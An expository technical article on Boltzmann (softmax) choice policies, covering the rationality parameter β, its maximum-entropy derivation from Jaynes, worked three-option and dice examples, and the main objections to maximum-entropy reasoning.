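# Boltzmann policies over rewards: the maximum-entropy justification and the rationality parameter

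## What a Boltzmann policy is

A Boltzmann policy is a rule for choosing randomly among options, with better options more likely to be chosen. It gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward measures how good the option is and β controls how much the rewards affect the choice. The name comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century work on gases, which led to a formula for how likely a physical system at a given temperature is to be in a state of a given energy. A Boltzmann policy has the same form, with energy replaced by negative reward. Machine-learning researchers usually call the formula softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

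*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists psychology, economics and AI among the fields that use the Boltzmann policy to model human choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. One well-known argument for it uses the principle of maximum entropy, set out by the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, under which a forecaster should assume no more than the evidence supports. People use the formula for at least three different purposes, and how much this argument proves depends on the purpose.

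### The formula

An option is anything the chooser could pick: a dish, a route to work, a move in a game, a reply that a chatbot might send. The reward of option a, written r(a), is a number for how good that option is. It can be negative. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation. "Always take the best one" is a policy, and so is "roll a die". With only one situation in play, π(a) is enough notation for the probability of option a, and the Boltzmann policy is

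π(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every available option b, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential turns any reward, negative ones included, into a positive number. Dividing by the sum then makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a choice has consequences further on, the number in the exponent has to cover them too, so reinforcement learning puts there the total reward that the agent can expect after taking the option.

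Franke and Degen point out in their tutorial *The softmax function* that infinitely many other formulas would turn rewards into probabilities, so choosing the exponential needs an argument.

The factor β is called the rationality parameter, or sometimes the optimality parameter. Its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature, as in physics. A higher temperature makes choices more random.

One more quantity is needed, a measure of how random a policy is. The standard one is Shannon's entropy,

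H = −Σ p log p

where p runs over the probabilities of the options and the logarithm is the natural one. The quantity −log p measures how surprising it is to see an event of probability p, so H is the average surprise of someone who knows the policy and watches the choices come in. It is 0 if one option is certain. For n options it reaches its highest value, log n, when all of them are equally likely.

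### Three options worth 0, 1 and 2

Suppose there are three options, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the three exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The same arithmetic for other values of β gives this:

| β | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 | Mean reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
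| −1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.99 | 0.04 |

At β = 0 the rewards have no effect, and the policy chooses each of the three options with equal probability. As β grows, the mean reward rises towards 2 and the entropy falls towards 0. The mean reward rises more slowly as β increases, gaining 0.58 between β = 0 and β = 1 but only 0.28 between β = 1 and β = 2. In the limit β → ∞ the policy always takes the best option, or splits evenly between the best ones if several tie. No finite β reaches this limit, and even at β = 5 the policy has about one chance in 22,000 of choosing the worst option.

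Negative values of β reverse the preference, and as β → −∞ the policy converges to choosing the worst option. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a chooser at that limit as perfectly "anti-rational". Most authors require β to be zero or more.

The easiest way to get a feel for β is to look at two options at a time. Divide one probability by the other and the denominators cancel:

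π(a) / π(b) = exp(β (r(a) − r(b)))

At β = 1, an option that is better by one unit of reward is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the alternative. At β = 2 it is 7.4 times as likely, which is 2.7 squared, and at β = 5 about 150 times. Franke and Degen therefore read β as the log-odds per unit of reward, which is the logarithm of this ratio when the rewards differ by 1. If these are the only two options, the better one has a probability of 0.73 at β = 1, and the formula is then the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

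### What β means without a scale

That ratio depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 produce the same probabilities as those in the table, and so do −2, −1 and 0, because adding a constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The model therefore predicts the same choice probabilities for someone choosing among three awful meals as for someone choosing among three wonderful ones, provided the gaps in reward between the meals are the same. Under this model, an observer can't tell from their choices how good the meals were overall.

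Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change the policy, but dividing β by the same constant undoes the change. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 while keeping β at 1 gives probabilities of 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867, the same as in the row for β = 2. The policy depends on the rewards only through the product β × r, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. An economist who measures reward in dollars and gets β = 1 would have got β = 0.01 by measuring in cents.

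This creates a problem for estimating β from behaviour. Suppose Ann's choices between pizza and pasta fit β = 2 and Ben's fit β = 1, on a scale that puts the two dishes one unit apart for both of them. Ann may be the more careful chooser, or the difference between pizza and pasta may matter twice as much to her. More choices from the same menu can't settle which, because both explanations predict the same frequencies. Pitis notes that choice data identify only the product of β and the reward scale, and that a claim about the "right" temperature is vacuous until someone fixes the scale.

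*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods for training AI systems on people's judgments, reaches the same conclusion from the practical side. The usual model there sets β to 1, and estimating β instead requires a calibration reward function that fixes the reward scale using information other than the choices. Setting β to 1 is harmless if the rewards can be rescaled to fit the data, but it is a convention about units and gives no evidence of how reliably people choose.

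β measures how strongly choices respond to differences in reward. Performance also depends on the available options, so β does not measure it even when the reward scale is fixed. Franke and Degen compare Alex, whose three options are worth 0, 1 and 1, with Bo, whose three are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Alex needs a β of about 0.41 to average 0.75. Bo needs about 1.67, roughly four times as much, because Bo has only one option worth 1 while Alex has two.

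The scale problem also arises in engineering. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm that trains simulated robots to collect reward while keeping their behaviour random. (The paper writes the temperature as α, which Franke and Degen use for its inverse.) Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it divides the effective temperature by ten. When Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale on a simulated four-legged walker, small rewards gave a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit the reward. Large rewards gave fast early learning, then a nearly deterministic policy stuck in a poor solution. The best scale differed from task to task, and they found it was the only setting that needed tuning.

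### Predicting, designing and exploring

People use Boltzmann policies to predict another person's choices, to set an objective for an agent, or to give a learner a way to explore. The formula is the same in each role, but the justification differs, and an argument that supports it in one role may give no support in another.

A Boltzmann policy can be used to predict a person's choices. Franke and Degen, for example, ask whether a diner will order pizza, pasta or salad. If a restaurant puts this diner's rewards at 2, 1 and 0, then at β = 1 it should expect a pizza order on about two visits in three. The probabilities reflect the restaurant's uncertainty about the diner's mistakes, moods and anything else it cannot see. Jeon and colleagues use the formula in this way, with β as a coefficient for how rational the person is, and then infer the rewards that would explain the person's choices.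 *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that such methods normally hold β fixed, as a single number for how noisy human feedback is overall. Evidence that people choose this way, or nearly enough for the purpose, would justify this use of the formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cautions that the formula is not the only plausible model of roughly rational choice.

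Suppose a designer wants a music app to play songs the listener likes without playing the same one all day. The designer can score the app on mean reward plus temperature times entropy, the objective that Haarnoja and colleagues give their robots. Suppose three songs have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the temperature is 1. Always playing the top song scores 2. Playing all three equally often scores 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The Boltzmann policy with β = 1 scores 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, the highest possible score. It plays the middle song about a quarter of the time because the added variety raises the score, not by mistake. Justifying this policy requires a reason to trade reward for variety at that rate, rather than data about how humans behave. Pitis makes this distinction explicitly, using axioms to constrain what an agent should do, whereas the psychologist R. Duncan Luce used similar axioms in 1959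 to model what people do.

A Boltzmann policy can also be used for exploration, as when a film viewer does not yet know which genres they enjoy. The numbers in the exponent are then the viewer's current guesses, and choosing at random has a benefit it lacked before, because each film improves a guess. A viewer with a high β may settle on whatever happened to look good in the first week, while one with a low β sits through a lot of dull films. This is the only role in which β directly trades exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (taking what looks best now). The policy is judged in this role by how much reward the learner gives up over time compared with other ways of exploring.

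If the chooser already knows the rewards, that trade does not exist, because choosing at random lowers expected reward and gives the chooser no new information. Pitis proves that an agent's expected reward never falls as β rises, so long as its policy is the exact solution for known rewards, and the table shows the same thing on a small scale. Franke and Degen offer "optimal balance between exploration and exploitation" as one reading of the formula. They argue that in a changing world it is wise to spread choices as widely as a target average allows, to notice when something improves. They call this rationale informal and intuitive, which seems right, because the formula does not include how uncertain the chooser is about each option and so cannot direct the extra tries towards the options most worth learning about.

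The roles are easy to confuse because they often occur in the same situation. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a recommendation system that makes predictions about a film viewer who is still exploring genres. They warn that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration", because with a fixed β it describes a persistent inability to pick the best option. They add that it could model exploration if β grew without limit over time. To represent a viewer who learns, they must separately assume that the viewer's guesses converge on the true rewards.

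Randomness has two roles in soft actor-critic. Entropy is part of the agent's objective, so formally the designer wants randomness for its own sake. But Haarnoja and colleagues also credit the entropy term with improving exploration during training. When they measured performance, they had the agent take the average action of its policy instead of a random sample, which generally earned more reward.

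## Jaynes, 1957: why maximising entropy gives an exponential in reward

Boltzmann wanted to know how the molecules of a gas share its energy. His 1877 paper, translated into English by Sharp and Matschinsky (2015) in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann’s Paper*, includes an example in which seven molecules share seven units of energy. There are 1,716 ways to distribute the units. Boltzmann grouped them by how many molecules had each energy, which gives fifteen patterns, and looked for the pattern that could arise in the most ways. It has three molecules with no energy, two with one unit, one with two and one with three, and it can arise in 420 ways. When the number of molecules is very large, the number at each energy in the most common pattern falls exponentially, by the same factor for each extra unit. The translators credit this distribution with explaining, among other things, how air thins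 with height and why evaporation cools.

The physicist J. Willard Gibbs reached the same formula in 1902 by another route. He gave probabilities to the states of a whole system rather than of one molecule, using a fictitious collection of copies of the system (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, 2004). He fixed the average energy of the copies and picked the distribution with the lowest average log-probability, which is the one with the highest entropy. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes complains that Gibbs never clearly explained why anyone should minimise that quantity, and that the method stayed controversial for sixty years.

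Jaynes's own answer depended on Claude Shannon, who had derived the entropy formula in 1948 from a problem in communication. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that Jaynes came across Shannon's work as a graduate student at Princeton and later called it the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, treated the physicists' rules as a form of inference, in which probabilities describe what someone with partial knowledge should expect. The highest-entropy distribution is then "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and it remains the best estimate from the available information even if an experiment later contradicts it. The argument applies to any quantity with a known average, so reward can take the place of energy. The form of the resulting distribution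 follows by algebra, whether or not anyone ought to maximise entropy.

### Maximising entropy with a known mean

Suppose an observer knows only that someone chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 2, and that the choices average 1.5 in the long run. Many policies have that average. If the worst option has probability p, the middle one must have probability 0.5 − 2p and the best 0.5 + p, so p can be anything from 0 to 0.25. Jaynes's rule is to pick the policy with the highest entropy among these.

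In general there are n options with rewards r₁ to rₙ and a known mean m, and the problem is to

maximise H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ rᵢ = m

The algebra is the same whether m is an average that an observer has measured or a level of reward that the chooser is content with.

The usual tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown weight. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, rejects maximum entropy as a general rule of inference but writes out the steps for physical quantities, and they carry over to reward unchanged. With weights α and β, the expression to maximise is

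L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + β(Σ pᵢ rᵢ − m)

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one probability leaves L where it was, so the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ must be zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + α + β rᵢ = 0

The logarithm comes from the entropy, and this equation makes it a straight-line function of reward. Undoing the logarithm gives

pᵢ = exp(α − 1) exp(β rᵢ)

The first factor is the same for every option, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so it equals 1/Z, where Z = Σ exp(β rⱼ) is what physicists call the partition function. This gives the Boltzmann policy, exp(β rᵢ)/Z, where β is the multiplier on the reward constraint.

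The three-option case gives the same result with almost no calculus. Moving a small amount of probability from the middle option to the other two, half to each, keeps the total at 1 and the mean at 1.5. If the entropy is already at its maximum, neither this change nor its reverse can raise it, which is only possible if the square of the middle probability equals the product of the outer two. The probability therefore changes by the same factor from worst to middle as from middle to best, just as each extra unit of energy in Boltzmann's gas changes the number of molecules by a constant factor.

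Call that factor x, which is exp(β). The probabilities are then in the proportions 1, x and x², and a mean of 1.5 requires

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5

which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive root is x = (1 + √13)/2, about 2.303, so β = 0.834. (A solution by hand is possible with three options and one average, as MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy* notes; larger problems usually need a computer.) The probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and the entropy is 0.90.

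The two distributions at the ends of the family have lower entropy. Probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.25, 0 and 0.75 have an entropy of 0.56. Both give an average reward of 1.5, but that average gives an observer no reason to assume that this person never takes the worst option, as the first distribution implies, or never takes the middle one, as the second does.

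### Why the maximum is unique

Setting a derivative to zero finds a candidate. It takes another argument to prove that the candidate is a maximum, and that no other distribution ties with it. The proof uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

This is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = q/p gives

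−KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

where the sums run over the options to which p gives some probability. Equality needs q/p = 1 for all of those options, and then p and q are the same distribution.

Now let q be the Boltzmann policy with mean m, and let p be any distribution with the same mean. The logarithm of q for each option is β r − log Z. Its average under p is β m − log Z, and its average under q is the same, because the two means agree. Therefore

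KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − (β m − log Z)

H(q) = −(β m − log Z)

and subtracting one line from the other leaves

H(q) − H(p) = KL(p‖q)

If a policy has the required mean reward, its entropy is lower than the Boltzmann policy's by its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy, which is positive unless the two are identical. For the two alternatives above, the differences are 0.21 and 0.34. Grünwald, in the lecture slides *Maximum Entropy*, calls the proof "strange (but correct)", since it starts by assuming the answer and then shows that no other policy with the same mean reward has higher entropy.

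### One β for each mean

The proof took for granted that some Boltzmann policy has mean m. To see when that is true, differentiate log Z with respect to β:

d(log Z)/dβ = Σ r exp(β r) / Z = E[r]

The slope of log Z is the mean reward. Differentiating again, with the quotient rule, gives

dE[r]/dβ = E[r²] − (E[r])² = Var(r)

which is the variance of the reward, the usual measure of how widely the rewards of the chosen options spread around their mean. A variance is positive unless every option has the same reward, so the mean always rises with β. It starts near the lowest reward when β is very negative and approaches the highest as β grows, passing each value in between exactly once. So any mean strictly between the extremes picks out one β. A mean equal to the plain average of the rewards gives β = 0, and a lower one gives a negative β. No finite β produces the extremes themselves.

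The identity also explains why mean reward rises more and more slowly in the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The variance there is 0.67 at β = 0, 0.42 at β = 1, 0.16 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5. This makes a large β hard to estimate from behaviour. A β of 4 gives a mean of 1.981 and a β of 5 gives 1.993, so when someone nearly always picks the best option, a small error in the measured mean produces a large error in the estimate of β.

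The multiplier β is also the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the required mean m rises. The maximum entropy at mean m is log Z − β m, and its slope as m changes is −β. At a mean of 1.5, β is 0.834, so raising the required mean to 1.51 lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.834 × 0.01, or 0.0083.

### Jaynes's die

Jaynes's best-known illustration involves a die rather than an agent making choices. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes it from Jaynes's 1962 lectures. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports an average of 4.5 spots, not the 3.5 expected of a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

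The number of spots replaces reward, and the answer is a Boltzmann distribution with β = 0.371, which makes each face 1.45 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot. (Van Enk puts a minus sign in the exponent, as physicists do, so the multiplier there is −0.371.) The table gives Jaynes's answer and the answer to a variant in which we are also told that a quarter of the tosses were sixes.

| Face | Average of 4.5 | Average of 4.5, and a quarter sixes |
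|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.345 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.250 |

The second column of probabilities follows Jaynes's 1968 rule that each known average gets its own multiplier, which is zero if the information is redundant. The frequency of sixes is not redundant, because it differs from the 0.347 in the first column. The probabilities of faces one to five still rise by a constant factor from each face to the next, now 1.76, but six no longer fits the pattern and five is the most likely face. The exponential in reward therefore depends as much on the constraint as on the entropy. An observer who knows only the mean reward gets a Boltzmann policy, but one who also knows, say, that the chooser is allergic to one of the dishes will usually get a different policy.

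Even when only the average is known, the maximum-entropy answer is a forecast from very little evidence. A die that showed only fours and fives, equally often, would also average 4.5, and Grünwald says the answer can't be more than a "first rather wild guess" at the true distribution. Van Enk illustrates this uncertainty by applying maximum entropy to beliefs about the die's underlying chances, instead of directly to the next toss, and gets a probability of 0.38 for a six, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Jaynes originally printed the probabilities to five digits, which are arithmetically correct but more precise than anyone's knowledge of the die could be from the average alone.

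### The trade-off and its value

In everything so far the mean came first and β followed from it. A designer can go the other way, choosing a positive β and then maximising

E[r] + H/β

with no constraint on the mean. This is the objective that the designer set for the music app. The step from the uniqueness proof solves this problem too. For any policy p at all, whatever its mean,

KL(p‖q) = log Z − β E[r] − H(p)

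where E[r] is the mean reward under p and q is the Boltzmann policy for the chosen β. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

E[r] + H(p)/β = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖q)

The designer has no control over the first term on the right, which depends only on the rewards and β. The second term subtracts a penalty that disappears only when p = q. So the Boltzmann policy is the one best policy, and the best score is

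(1/β) log Σ exp(β r)

a formula that goes by the name log-sum-exp. For the three songs at β = 1 it gives log 11.107 = 2.41, the score that the app reached.

The observer and the designer therefore arrive at the same policy. The observer starts from a mean reward of 1.5 and solves for β = 0.834, while the designer sets β = 0.834, a temperature of 1.20, and gets a policy with that mean.

Both versions can be recovered from log-sum-exp. Its derivative with respect to an option's reward is that option's probability. For example, raising the middle song's reward by 0.01 at β = 1 raises the best score by about 0.0025, because the app plays that song about a quarter of the time. Differentiating the best score with respect to each reward therefore recovers the whole policy. The derivative of log Z with respect to β, as above, gives the mean reward.

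The formula also behaves like a softened maximum. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large, so the score lies between the highest reward and the highest reward plus (log n)/β. At β = 1, this bound puts the score for the three songs between 2 and 3.10. At β = 5, the score is 2.001, barely above the top song's reward of 2, because variety counts for little.

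### Fitting β to observed choices

A statistician with a record of someone's choices would normally not mention entropy. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the β that makes the record most probable. Suppose there are N choices with an average reward of r̄, on a reward scale that someone has already fixed, and suppose that each choice is an independent draw from a Boltzmann policy. The log of the probability of the whole record is

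N (β r̄ − log Z)

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is N(r̄ − E[r]), which is zero when the model's mean reward equals the observed mean. The second derivative is −N Var(r), which is negative, so this point is the maximum. The fitted β is therefore the one Jaynes's method gives for m = r̄. Shalizi states the general result that the maximum-entropy distribution is the maximum-likelihood estimate within its family.

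These two searches give the same answer. Jaynes searches all distributions with the observed mean for the one with the highest entropy, while the statistician searches only Boltzmann policies, whatever their means, for the one with the highest likelihood. The two problems are dual, and the highest log-likelihood is −N times the highest entropy. Neither search gives a finite β if someone has taken the best option on all ten occasions, because the likelihood keeps rising as β grows.

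The likelihood depends on the record only through its average. Grünwald considers this property the main reason why statisticians use such models so often, whether or not they describe reality well. For example, two people might each make 100 choices among the options worth 0, 1 and 2. One takes the middle option 50 times and the best 50 times. The other takes the worst 25 times and the best 75 times. Both average 1.5, so both get β = 0.834 and the same likelihood. The fitted model reproduces the mean exactly, but it would do so for any record with that average, so the match is no evidence that either person chooses this way. The frequencies of the individual options are much more informative. Someone who followed the fitted policy would take the worst option about 12 times in 100, and the chance of never taking it in 100 choices, as the first person did, is about one in 230,000.

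## Why maximise entropy: the arguments and the objections since 1957

The Boltzmann policy has the highest entropy of any policy with the same mean reward. Nobody disputes this theorem, but statisticians, physicists and philosophers have disagreed since Jaynes's paper about whether someone who knows only the mean should use the Boltzmann policy as a forecast. The example with three options worth 0, 1 and 2 and a long-run average of 1.5 is enough to test most of the arguments. Its maximum-entropy forecast gives the options probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 respectively.

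### Adding nothing to the evidence

Jaynes's own argument treats entropy as a measure of missing information. Any forecast with less entropy than the average allows, such as 0, 0.5 and 0.5, implies knowledge that the average didn't provide, so he calls the highest-entropy forecast the "least biased estimate possible on the given information". If the observer knows only the list of options, the rule gives them all the same probability, as the older principle of indifference does.

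This argument assumes that Shannon's formula is the right measure of missing information and that the observer is indifferent between options. Neapolitan and Jiang question the second assumption in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (2014). In their example, a friend tosses a three-sided die, with faces numbered 1, 2 and 3, many times and reports an average of 2. The maximum-entropy forecast is 1/3 for each face. But an average of 2 is compatible with any probabilities p, 1 − 2p and p, where p is between 0 and 0.5. An observer who treats all those values of p as equally likely and averages over them gets 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Neapolitan and Jiang find this appealing because the middle face could have a probability as high as 1, while neither of the others can exceed 1/2.

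Both forecasts come from indifference, one over the die's faces and the other over its possible biases. For the three options, treating all probability assignments with an average of 1.5 as equally likely gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, which is close to the maximum-entropy forecast but not equal to it. "Add nothing to the evidence" therefore doesn't determine a single forecast until someone decides what to be indifferent about.

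### Counting the sequences

A more concrete argument counts the ways in which an average could have come about. Ten choices among the three options can average 1.5 in three ways:

| Worst option | Middle option | Best option | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 times | 5 times | 5 times | 252 |
| 1 time | 3 times | 6 times | 840 |
| 2 times | 1 time | 7 times | 360 |

If all sequences of ten choices are equally likely, the pattern in the middle row has a 58% probability given the average. It is also the pattern closest to the maximum-entropy forecast. Across the 1,452 sequences with that average, the probabilities of the three options for any single choice are 0.107, 0.285 and 0.607.

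The agreement improves quickly with length. In a hundred choices, 12 worst, 26 middle and 62 best can occur in about 150 million times as many orders as 50 middle and 50 best. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, states the general result, which Jaynes called the concentration phenomenon. Among the sequences with the required average, the fraction whose frequencies miss the maximum-entropy probabilities by more than any fixed margin shrinks exponentially with length.

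The underlying mathematics is Sanov's theorem, from the theory of large deviations, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. If each draw follows a distribution P, the chance that n independent draws have frequencies close to Q is roughly

exp(−n KL(Q‖P))

When P is uniform over k options, KL(Q‖P) equals log k − H(Q), so the least improbable frequencies with a given average are those with the highest entropy. Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, concludes that the method works in special circumstances as a shortcut for exact probability calculations, and that its success does not come from a general logic of induction.

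Real records are finite, so some averages can't occur exactly. For example, eleven choices can't average exactly 1.5, though ten can. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011) therefore allow a tolerance on the average and calculate how long the sequences must be for a chosen degree of concentration. Their version only counts possibilities, without using probabilities.

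Turning the count into a forecast, however, requires an assumption about how likely each sequence is. *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2015) answers Neapolitan and Jiang by assuming that all sequences are equally likely before any tosses. In 1,000 tosses with an average of 2, equal frequencies are then more than 10²⁴ times as likely as frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The calculation is right, but it assumes the point in dispute. If every bias of the die is equally likely before any tosses, then every pattern of counts is equally likely, but the individual sequences are not. The three rows of the table would each get a probability of 1/3.

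The premise that all sequences are equally likely is an odd description of a person. It describes someone with β = 0, who chooses without regard to reward, and the count then includes only the rare occasions when such a person happened to average 1.5. Taken literally, the premise also prevents any learning about the next choice. If a person picks uniformly and independently, their past choices give no information about the eleventh, which still has a probability of 1/3 for each option. The theorem describes a choice drawn from within the record, and applying it to future choices requires a further assumption that they will resemble past ones.

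### Shore and Johnson's consistency axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to justify maximising entropy without appealing to information or frequency. They asked what consistency requires of a rule for choosing a distribution under constraints. Their axioms require the rule to give a single answer that doesn't depend on how the observer labels the outcomes. The rule must also treat a subset of the outcomes the same way whether the observer considers it alone or as part of the whole, and give the same result for independent systems whether the observer treats them separately or jointly. They concluded that any rule meeting these requirements amounts to maximising Shannon's entropy, or its generalisation if the observer starts from a non-uniform distribution.

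Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, found that such proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. According to *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), the flaw is that when an observer has separate information about two systems, Shore and Johnson took the joint distribution to be the product of the two separate ones, even where nothing guaranteed that the systems were independent. Without that step, the axioms also admit the Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon's.

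The difference changes the shape of the policy. The Rényi entropy of order two is −log Σp². Maximising it for the three options, with a mean reward of 1.5, gives probabilities of 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. Each extra unit of reward adds 0.25 to the probability, whereas under the Boltzmann policy it multiplies the probability by a constant factor. For mean rewards above 5/3, the worst option gets zero probability.

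Steve Pressé and colleagues defended Shannon's entropy on the ground that the alternatives introduce biases that the data don't support. Suppose someone chooses lunch and dinner from menus with options worth 0, 1 and 2, their choices average 1.25 at each meal, and the observer knows nothing about how the two choices are related. The order-two rule gives the worst lunch and the worst dinner a probability of 0.208 each, but it gives both together 0.028 instead of the 0.043 that independence would imply. The rule therefore makes the choices correlated without any evidence that they are. Shannon's entropy never does this when the constraints concern the meals separately.

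That is a good reason to prefer Shannon's entropy if independence is the right default, but it is still an extra premise. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) reports that the original requirements allow the whole wider class. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) adds an axiom about reweighting that none of Shore and Johnson's axioms supplies, and this leaves the KL divergence as the only measure. Shalizi remarks of a related set of axioms, by Imre Csiszár, that none of the theorems seems to promise accurate inferences.

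### The forecaster's worst case

The fourth argument treats forecasting as a game. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) develops a result that goes back to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster announces probabilities q, someone makes a choice x, and the forecaster incurs a loss of −log q(x), known as log loss. The loss is small if q gave x a high probability and infinite if q gave x zero probability. The forecaster knows only that the mean reward is 1.5, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss over all ways of choosing that have this mean.

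The maximum-entropy forecast incurs a loss of 2.15 if the person takes the worst option, 1.32 for the middle one and 0.48 for the best. The loss is linear in reward because the logarithm of a Boltzmann probability is, so the expected loss depends only on the person's mean reward. For example, the average loss is 0.90 per choice whether the person splits evenly between the middle and best options or takes the worst a quarter of the time and the best otherwise.

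No other forecast can guarantee an expected loss as low as 0.90. If the person is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.834, any other forecast q has an expected loss of 0.90 plus the KL divergence of the person's policy from q. A uniform forecast always loses 1.10, and a forecast with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5 risks an infinite loss.

This argument has the clearest assumptions. The forecaster must be right about the mean, care about the worst case and face log loss, the natural penalty in data compression and some kinds of gambling. Other penalties lead to other entropies. With the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, the same reasoning leads to maximising 1 − Σp². At a mean of 1.5, that gives probabilities of 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583, the same forecast as maximising the Rényi entropy of order two. Grünwald and Dawid present their result as mathematical unification and say they neither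 advocate nor criticise the maximum-entropy approach. They also warn that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own.

### Where the average comes from

An observer usually has a record of choices but no direct knowledge of the expected reward. The standard practice is to set the expected reward equal to the average reward in the record. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that Jaynes failed to justify this step. If ten choices average a reward of 1.5, it doesn't logically follow that the expected reward of the next choice is 1.5. Other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities.

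Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, defends maximum entropy but accepts much of this objection. Caticha's remedy is to use entropy only for the form of the distribution, leave β unknown, and estimate it from the record by Bayesian methods. These begin with a prior distribution p(β), which describes what the observer believes about β before seeing any choices, and revise it in the light of the data. The most probable β after n choices with average r̄ then satisfies

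E[r] = r̄ + (1/n) × d log p(β)/dβ

The correction disappears as n grows, so the usual rule is safe for long records, but the correction can matter for short ones. With a normal prior on β (mean 0, standard deviation 1), ten choices averaging 1.5 give β = 0.70 and an expected reward of 1.43, compared with 0.834 and 1.5 under the usual rule. If someone takes the best option all ten times, β is about 1.8, whereas the usual rule makes it infinite. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) takes a related approach, giving the constraint a probability distribution that narrows as the sample grows.

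According to Caticha, the remedy works only if the observer already knows that average reward is the relevant quantity. Someone with a full record also knows the average of the squared rewards, of their cubes and of anything else, and each of these would produce a different family of policies. If the observer has only the data, Caticha writes, "the entropic engine cannot even get started". In studies of choice, the modeller supplies the assumption that average reward is the right summary.

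### Learning the average later

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a different problem in 1971, and Teddy Seidenfeld later developed it. Maximising entropy can violate the rule that a Bayesian's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is.

Before the observer learns the average, the rule gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer expects to hear that the average is either 0.5 or 1.5. The maximum-entropy probability of the middle option is 0.268 in both cases, so the observer already knows that the forecast for this option will fall. Someone who uses these probabilities as prices would pay 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next choice is the middle option, then sell it for 27 cents after hearing the average, losing 6 cents either way.

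The problem extends beyond those two averages. In a Boltzmann policy, the middle option has probability 1/(1 + x + 1/x), where x = exp(β). This is below 1/3 for every β except 0, so to avoid the conflict, someone completely ignorant would have to be certain in advance that β = 0.

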